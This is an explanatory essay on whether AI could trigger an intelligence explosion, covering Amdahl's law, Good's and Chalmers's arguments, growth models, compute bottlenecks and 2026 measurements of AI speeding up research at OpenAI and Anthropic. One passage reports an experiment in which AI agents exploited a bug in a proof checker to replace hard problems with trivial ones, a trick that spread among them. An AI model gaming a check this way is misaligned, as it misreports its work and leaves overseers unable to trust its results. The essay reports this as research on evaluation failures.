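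*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a Chinese news report from September, says that fifteen people took six years to translate the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important part of the classification. A team led from Tsinghua University used AI to translate that theorem and three more in seven months. A member of the team said that the full classification was still a very long way off, but Axiom announced it less than eight weeks later.

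The Tsinghua team also found that running independent tasks at the same time sped up the work by a factor of 4.2. Amdahl's law implies that at most 24 per cent of the work had to be done in sequence. Some of it did, because the system made changes one at a time if they might affect the whole project.

Both achievements were checks of known proofs, a task that suits large teams unusually well. Wiles and his successors had already worked out which statements were needed, so one agent could rely on a statement while another was still proving it. Someone looking for a new proof does not know which statements will be needed. AI systems have also found new mathematics. The introduction to Naam's article mentions OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and many attribute that solution to a large team of agents. But the times for Fermat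 and the classification do not show how quickly agents make discoveries.

Even here the agents ran into bottlenecks. In the first Fermat project, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of each other's work, and they succeeded only after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of the proof. When Martin and colleagues ran about 100 agents on one machine, it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power so often that they had to stop or restart more than half the runs. They solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine. Engineers can remove bottlenecks like these within weeks, but they can't remove the limits set by a cell's metabolism that quickly.

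### Fields that have to wait

Particle physics is at the other extreme. Peter Higgs and other theorists predicted a new particle in 1964, and physicists found it in 2012 with the Large Hadron Collider, which had taken about ten years to build. Faster theorists could have made the prediction sooner, and faster engineers could have shortened the design work, but the 27-kilometre tunnel would still have had to be dug.

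Laboratory biology has a similar problem. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5 per cent of a project. Doing both a hundred times as fast then saves less than 5 per cent of the total time. The essay also blames peer review, in which revisions can take years. Scientists could shorten that delay simply by deciding to, which they can't do with a slow experiment.

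The best reply to Kelly is that better thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a forum discussion, accepts that choosing experiments very well can partly make up for the time each one takes, though the slowest step still limits a complex process. The researchers Forethought interviewed work in a field where experiments compete for scarce chips, and they similarly expected AI to get much more out of each experiment by designing it better.

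Faster thinking can reduce s, the share of a project's time that Amdahl's law treats as fixed. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine for experiments and one for thinking. Making the thinking instantaneous would save only one month. But if the thinking also eliminated two-thirds of the experiments, the project would take three months.

A reader of *Thinkism* commented that scientists already experiment on detailed computer models of the physical world, and that such experiments are a form of thinking. Kelly had already written that people must test the models in real time. A new model does need testing, but the necessary experiments may already have been done. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years. It now predicts in minutes many shapes that would once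 have taken months of laboratory work. Protein folding was one of the problems in the scenario Kelly mocked. Existing data contained much of the answer, but AlphaFold could not have learned it without the fifty years of experiments that produced the data.

Better choices can also produce more results without making any single result arrive sooner. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If researchers could pick out the failures beforehand, the same number of trials would yield up to ten times as many useful drugs. But a trial that measures five-year survival would still take five years, unless researchers knew of an earlier sign that reliably predicted survival. A fast mind might find such a sign in the records of past patients, if their doctors had measured it.

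## The argument that machine intelligence would speed its own improvement

A fast mind would spend less time waiting for the physical world in AI research than in most fields, because so much of the work consists of writing and running programs. AI research also differs from biology or particle physics because a better AI system may help to build the next one, whereas a better drug does not help anyone discover the next drug. The argument for an intelligence explosion starts from this feedback.

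### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument in a few lines. With the last two steps spelled out, which Good left implicit, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any human could.
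4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. The same holds for the machine it designs, and for every machine after that.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

The first three steps are close to true by definition. The fifth is much less certain, and even if it holds, the total improvement may be small. Suppose that the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent more intelligent, which designs one that is 5 per cent more intelligent than itself, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine builds a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first.

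The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, restated the argument so that opponents could see which premise they had to reject:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

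Chalmers allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others. All three apply only if nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities. A war might interfere, or people might decide to stop, and Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely obstacle.

For the first premise, Chalmers pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan ought to manage it too. The second premise depends on the method they use. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't produce geniuses by getting better at it. Copying a brain more exactly wouldn't produce a smarter one either. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so Chalmers expected AI built in those ways to pass the human level soon after reaching it.

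The third premise rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This rules out the shrinking series above. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, over enough generations.

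As evidence, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability seems fairly small, yet Turing's designs led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) answers that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with a talent for design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. Both criticisms are fair, and they leave the thesis unsupported, but they don't show that it is false.

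### Kelly's doubts about the premises

In his 2006 essay, Kelly disputed the fifth step of Good's argument. He distinguished three kinds of minds: those that can imagine a greater mind, those that can build one, and those whose creations can go on to build an even greater one. Humans clearly belong to the first group. Kelly saw no proof that they belong to the second, and an intelligence explosion requires the third.

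Chalmers replies that it would be an odd coincidence if human intelligence lay exactly at the point where further progress stops. There was no reason for evolution to stop at a universal limit, or at the limit of what its products could build. This argument makes Kelly's first possibility, that people can't build a greater mind at all, rather unlikely. It is weaker against the idea that the process stops a few steps later.

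Kelly raised a more basic objection in a 2017 *Wired* essay, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He argued that intelligence has no single scale, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could match, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. Minds differ along many dimensions, and Kelly saw no reason to expect machines to surpass humans on all of them at once.

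Chalmers anticipated Kelly's objection in 2010 and restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires only an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since a program that is good at programming can write one that is better at it. Anything else that improves with programming skill will then improve rapidly too. In this form, the argument survives the objection, but its conclusion is weaker. Scientific skill may well improve with programming skill, but wisdom may not, and Chalmers himself doubted that happiness would.

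Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explore this possibility in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In one of their models, AI rapidly gets better at improving AI software, while the broad abilities that matter to the economy improve much more slowly. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, and expect its effects to be strongest in fields such as mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answers. The many dimensions of intelligence that Kelly describes would then affect what an intelligence explosion changed without determining whether one happened.

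### Faster computers, faster engineers

A second argument concerns speed alone. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), where he estimated that self-improving AI would arrive between 1991 and 2045. He also considered what would happen if the number of artificial researchers grew as well as their speed.

In 1996 Yudkowsky gave a very short version of the argument, which Chalmers quotes. It assumes that "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work". While humans do the work, two subjective years take two calendar years. Once AI systems of human ability do it, the first doubling still takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The intervals keep halving, as in hyperbolic growth, and add up to four years.

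Engineers would not have to wait for a whole doubling before they could use faster machines, so one can also let the speed rise continuously. If S is the speed of the AI engineers, the doubling rule makes S grow at a rate proportional to S. The engineers also live through S years of work in each calendar year, which supplies a second factor of S:

dS/dt = (ln 2 / 2) × S²

The formula now reaches infinity after 2.9 years instead of four.

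In Yudkowsky's version, the engineers never become cleverer, while Good's machines could become cleverer without thinking faster. Chalmers treats the speed and intelligence explosions as independent but notes that they work well together. If each generation is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within the same four years.

The argument's weak point is that Yudkowsky measured "work" in subjective years, as if making a chip consisted entirely of thinking. In an article he later marked obsolete, he used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021. Thorstad notes that making chips also involves mining materials, building factories and generating power. For this reason, many recent models hold the stock of chips fixed to test whether better software alone could sustain the feedback.

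### The growth equation

One equation covers all these cases. Let A be the level of AI technology, and suppose that

dA/dt = cA^k

where c is a constant and k measures how strongly progress feeds on itself. Separating the variables and integrating shows that each doubling of A takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before. If k is below 1, doublings take longer and longer. If k is exactly 1, they all take the same time, and growth is exponential. If k is above 1, they get shorter by a constant factor, and their total length is finite.

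The table compares four values of k, with A starting at 1 and the first doubling always taking a year.

| k | Each doubling compared with the last | A after five years | Formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115 per cent as long | 16 | never |
| 1 | equally long | 32 | never |
| 1.2 | 87 per cent as long | 183 | after 7.7 years |
| 2 | half as long | no value | after 2 years |

Yudkowsky's argument is the case k = 2. With k = 1.2, growth still becomes infinite in theory, but there is much more time to notice it beforehand. The early years, however, look much like ordinary exponential growth. The second doubling takes 318 days instead of 365, a difference that would be hard to detect with today's rough measures of AI progress.

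Thorstad objects that advocates of a singularity must show that growth will keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude, not just that it is accelerating. This is right. The equation treats k as constant, but nothing in Good's or Yudkowsky's reasoning guarantees that it is.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

The usual reason to expect a small k is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back, so the remaining fish are hard to catch. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor engineers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but their research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers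 with machines won't remove it.

Everyone in the debate accepts that ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about how fast. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling requires less than twice as much research as the last, the larger workforce finishes it sooner. If it requires more than twice as much, the workforce takes longer, and progress fizzles out.

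Daniel Eth, Tom Davidson and their colleagues express this with r, the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. When r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last, provided that AI can do all the research and nothing else runs short. If researchers are also just as productive working in parallel, then k = 2 − 1/r, so k = 1.2 corresponds to r = 1.25. Yudkowsky's k = 2 would require an infinite r, because he assumed that doublings never get harder.

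Moore's law shows why the exact value of r matters. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, which gives an r of about 5. Thorstad uses this as an example of severely diminishing returns, but it would be well on the explosive side of the line if chips could do the research that improves chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a survey mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, adds that the eighteen-fold increase took more than forty years with human researchers. A company might start twenty times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours or weeks.

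For AI software, estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. During steady growth, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both quantities to have tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. But the published estimates they list for efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1.

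Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, obtained a central estimate of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The next table gives the corresponding doubling times, again assuming no loss from working in parallel.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
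| 0.45 (low end) | 4.7 times as much | 2.3 times as long |
| 1 | twice as much | equally long |
| 1.07 (central estimate) | 1.9 times as much | 96 per cent as long |
| 2.52 (high end) | 1.3 times as much | 66 per cent as long |
| 5 (Moore's law) | 1.15 times as much | 57 per cent as long |

The interval is too wide to support a forecast. It includes both a process that stalls almost at once and one in which ten doublings take less than three times as long as the first.

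Thorstad also questions how much a doubling of efficiency improves performance. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

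The objection depends heavily on the scale used to measure AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues use an index that also rises in a straight line while effective computing power grows exponentially, gaining about four and a half points with each doubling. They calculate that this is compatible with an explosion if each extra point raises the output of AI research by more than about 15 per cent.

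### Scarce computing power

AI researchers need computers for their experiments as well as for running their AI assistants. If a company suddenly had a million digital researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might have to wait for computing time.

How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 2, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads companies to use 2 per cent more computing per worker. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like cars and drivers, and the scarcer one limits progress.

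Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They calculated it in two ways and got opposite answers.

| What counts as the second input | Estimate of σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computing power | 2.58 | strong substitutes |
| Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 | strong complements |

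A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two results differ because the largest models kept growing. The price of a given amount of computation fell steeply compared with wages, and companies shifted their spending from people to computing, so they were treating computing as a substitute for people. But an experiment near the frontier used far more computation each year, so its price rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing even as these experiments became more expensive, so they probably couldn't do without them.

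Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is below 1, a software explosion can happen only if it would also have happened with a fixed number of human researchers, which they think is fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion is at least possible.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and no figures for the computing used in research. They assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development computing. The level of the ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second result could be badly wrong if it had changed.

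One reply to the bottleneck is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests.

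That could be difficult, since some improvements show their value only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit them. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then stop, however good the software. They also suggest a more hopeful reading, in which researchers may have looked mainly for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for different methods.

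### Tasks that still need people

The condition that r exceed 1 assumes that AI does all the research. In practice AI does only some of the tasks, and by Amdahl's law the tasks left to humans could limit the speed of the whole process. Tadepalli's model accounts for this by separating progress in capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much of that work a given amount of computing power can do.

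Earlier models of research treated the number of researchers and their ability as interchangeable, so that enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If the earlier models were right, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

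In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people still hold up the work. If only capability improves, AI takes on more and more tasks with the same chips, so each task gets less computing power. Each kind of progress has its own r, and both values must be above 1.

The model allows some substitution between tasks, so the tasks left to humans limit progress less than Amdahl's law suggests. If AI could do 90 per cent of the tasks and had unlimited computing power, Amdahl's law would allow a tenfold speed-up. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for the elasticity between tasks, the limit is about 370 times the output of the human researchers alone. AI never takes over every task in this model, but an explosion can still happen because the human share of tasks shrinks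 fast enough.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli used measurements by the evaluation organisation METR of the longest tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes. That length has doubled every four to seven months. The resulting r is 3.45 for capability (interval 0.60 to 8.22), compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

Tadepalli then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from the uncertain ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. No explosions occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 per cent of runs in the fastest fifth. Knowing that rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

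The 49 per cent figure is not a real-world forecast. Tadepalli deliberately left out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu investigated would lower the figure. The model also holds the number of chips fixed, whereas companies keep buying more.

### Too many researchers at once

The growth equation also accounts for coordination difficulties, which Epoch AI thinks could delay a singularity. Economists represent them with an exponent, λ (lambda). If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast. If it is 0.7, doubling them makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

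A loss of that size can decide the outcome. Here k = 1 + λ − β, where β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.8, lowering λ from 1 to 0.7 reduces k from 1.2 to 0.9, and progress gradually slows instead of reaching infinity at a finite date.

One reply is that the estimates of r already include some of the loss from researchers duplicating one another's work, because they come from years in which AI companies roughly tripled their research effort annually. The estimates are less reliable for a sudden jump to a million copies, which is far outside the range of the data.

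Even researchers who think very fast also have to wait for each new system before it can help them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay in a model of the whole development process. The model's reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use, compares the extra research each improvement makes possible with the rising difficulty of further progress. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

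However much research a company does, each development cycle can multiply an improvement by no more than a certain number. If that number is 2 and a new system takes three months to train, test and put to work, the gains can at most double every three months. Kelly's five minutes would require a development cycle measured in minutes.

Competition can have the opposite effect. In Burtsev's model, laboratories learn from one another, and their combined feedback can be self-sustaining even if no single laboratory's would be. Suppose that each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory passes the threshold of 1 alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

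### Explosion, steady acceleration or fizzling out

Cunningham and colleagues model whether AI would speed its own improvement by multiplying three numbers: the returns to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient software. If the product stays above 1, progress accelerates without any more people or chips. In this model, the ability of machines to design better machines is not enough for an explosion, because any of the three numbers can be too small. Good treated that ability as sufficient.

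Their rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is that each point on the capability index raised research productivity by at most about 9 per cent, compared with the 15 per cent required. The product is then about 0.6. Each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. The feedback speeds up progress substantially, but growth continues only as long as companies add people and chips.

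People most often overlook this case, in which progress can fall well short of an explosion and still be much faster than it would have been without AI. With fixed inputs, growth would be exactly exponential only if the product equaled 1 and stayed there, which would be a remarkable coincidence. AI software has improved roughly exponentially so far because its inputs have grown exponentially.

Cunningham and colleagues think the product has been rising, but it can also fall, and they show how a real acceleration could prove temporary. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the total would only halve. Some improvements are also tightly limited. Software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its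 efficiency.

More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve AI further. This feedback loop outside the laboratory is slower, but with it, AI progress could keep accelerating even if software improvements alone were not enough. The result would depend on how fast people can build power stations and chip factories, and on whether investors continue to pay for them.

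Genewein and colleagues discuss another requirement for self-improvement, a reliable way to tell whether a new system is better than the old one. A chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who won. General intelligence has no comparable test, especially beyond the human level. They describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some of the agents protested and tried to alert the organisers. A self-improvement process that relied on a faulty test could quickly select for the wrong changes.

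AI may help design better tests and find ways around a shortage of data or computing power. Genewein and colleagues list a possible remedy for each bottleneck they consider. They don't claim to know which will work, and treat that as a question for research.

### Physical limits

No physical quantity will follow the growth equation to infinity. Energy is finite, signals cannot travel faster than light, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing more of them into the same space makes chips harder to cool. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to run into similar constraints, and Chalmers agrees that they rule out an endless intelligence explosion.

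Researchers disagree about how much room for improvement is left. Chalmers sees little reason to think the human brain is near the limits of what physics allows. Evolution built it out of cells, with a limited energy supply, and it had to fit through the birth canal. If machines could go far beyond it, their improvement could eventually level off and still leave human abilities far behind. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect an S-shaped curve and say nobody knows where it will bend. In Burtsev's model, progress slows before it reaches the limit, because it gets harder as the limit approaches and the reproduction number falls below 1.

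If there is a ceiling on AI improvement, Kelly's sentence depends much more on whether k is 2 or 1.2. Suppose again that the first doubling takes a year, and that physics allows AI to improve a millionfold. With k = 1.2, AI would come close to that limit in a little over seven years, and its fastest doubling would take 26 days. It would have to improve by a factor of about 10^25 before its doubling time fell below five minutes. With k = 2, it would need to improve only 131,000-fold, as calculated earlier.

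## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and an outside evaluator published detailed measurements from inside AI companies, where AI systems now do a large and growing share of the work. By one estimate, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Researchers disagree about how much of that speed-up AI caused, and nobody has shown that it would continue if the companies stopped adding people and chips.

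### What would count as evidence

AI could speed up single tasks, such as fixing a bug, research as a whole, so that a company finds more improvements each month, or the gains in capability from one model to the next. Each can happen without the next, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three. A programmer who writes code twice as fast may still wait a week for scarce chips to test it on. Even if a company tests twice as many ideas, its models may not improve any faster, because the best ideas have already been used.

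Faster gains in capability are the closest of the three to the feedback loop that Good described, but they can have other causes. The research group Epoch AI combines many AI tests into one index. The best score on that index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model.

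AI could not have contributed much to that acceleration, because it still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in January 2025. People had found a better way to train models. So a near-doubling in the pace of progress is not a reliable sign that AI has begun to improve itself.

The cleanest test would be to hold a laboratory's staff and chips constant and see whether its progress kept accelerating. No company has published such an experiment. Staff, chips, training methods and AI assistance have all changed together, so analysts have to separate their effects afterwards.

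### Longer tasks, and the trouble with asking people

METR's best-known measure, which Tadepalli used to estimate capability, is the length of task that AI can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Understanding AI's figures for individual models suggest that it later grew faster. It rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. It then reached three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, an average doubling time of under four months.

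A model that can do a three-hour task may save a person less than three hours, because someone has to describe the task, check the result and repair it if necessary. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. By February 2026, METR (2026) had data suggesting that newer models speed developers up, but the trial no longer gave reliable measurements, partly because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

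The 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust staff surveys. In February Anthropic cited one in arguing that the risks from automated research were low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and judged that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing could influence the answers.

### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI measures its agents' activity as well as its staff's opinions of them. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked.

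Each active researcher also ran more experiments in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that it had far more computing power by then, and extra chips allow more experiments with or without agents. Researchers were also posting fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its troubleshooting sessions. Extra computing power explains these changes less easily. They are fairly good evidence that tasks were getting faster, but weak evidence of how many useful ideas the researchers had.

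In November, OpenAI published a follow-up with estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two task lengths.

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
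| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

In October the agents succeeded more often at the longer tasks than they had at the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. This fits METR's trend and is useful confirmation of it, because METR's figures come from standard tests while OpenAI's come from real work.

The numbers are less reliable than they appear. The task lengths are estimates, because nobody timed a person doing the same tasks. For the September report, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate could rise because they have learned which ones suit an agent, or fall because they have started to hand over harder ones.

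Success also varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. That software matters for the feedback loop because making it more efficient would let the same chips run more AI researchers.

As a rough estimate from Amdahl's law, if agents took over 46 per cent of a researcher's work, needed no supervision and left the rest unchanged, the researcher could get through at most 1.85 times as much. At 35 per cent, the limit is 1.54 times. The real effect could be larger, because agents also help with tasks they cannot finish alone, or smaller, because people spend time checking the agents' work.

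OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which results to pursue.

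Spending on agents has risen faster than their success rate. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and $2,400 in October. The heaviest users use as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The fourfold rise in two months shows that OpenAI finds the agents worth using, but spending can't show whether they have increased research output.

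### Anthropic's code and what it is worth

Anthropic published its own figures in June in *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark) and added more in September. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote, summarises both sets. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development (R&D) work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

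The gap between 80 and 26 per cent shows how misleading code can be as a measure of research, since much of a researcher's job is choosing ideas, designing tests and interpreting results. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, wrote a post that tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much more productive its staff had become. A discussion of the post illustrates this with a simple model. It assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that every finding needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and produce twice as many findings, with twice as much code.

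On those assumptions, code output can never more than double. If it rises much further, either some of the extra code is worth less, or AI has sped up the other work too, or code can partly replace that work, for example when people test many rough ideas instead of thinking hard about a few. Research has accelerated in proportion only if AI has sped up the other work too. One participant in the discussion described extra code being worth less in product development, where easier coding let people try more ideas but they found good ones about as often as before.

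Chan and colleagues give examples of AI doing the other work. AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research, and in some settings they predict more accurately which research ideas will succeed. An automated system also generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. But GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers could complete, and getting a paper into a workshop is much easier than improving a leading model.

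### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

If computing power for experiments is the main bottleneck, AI will help most by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran them, so a model could not score well just by being a good programmer.

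Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, they would have matched the experts in early summer.

The trend matters more than the comparison with people, because Whitfill and Wu had argued that an intelligence explosion would require AI to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and that a fixed advantage would not be enough. *TasteVal* is evidence that AI has been getting better at this, though only over ten months. Eight tasks are also a small sample, and the benefits of some improvements appear only in models far too large for such a test.

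### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on capability comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time workers, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They examined internal data on test scores, training, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method and the results.

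METR used Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which covers models the company has not released. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period falls almost entirely after the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024, so the later speed-up is in addition to that one.

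The estimate depends on several choices, and other calculations give different results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) collects two earlier figures from the reports Anthropic issues with its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives another, which METR calculated from a private Anthropic report.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period | Source |
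|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times | Bot Mutiny |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Bot Mutiny |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | Bot Mutiny |
| One leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 times | Brinsa |
| Report on a Claude Haiku model | about 1.7 times | Mowshowitz |
| Report on Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 times | Mowshowitz |

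METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could conclude that the pace was unchanged except for a single jump with Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make that conclusion much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

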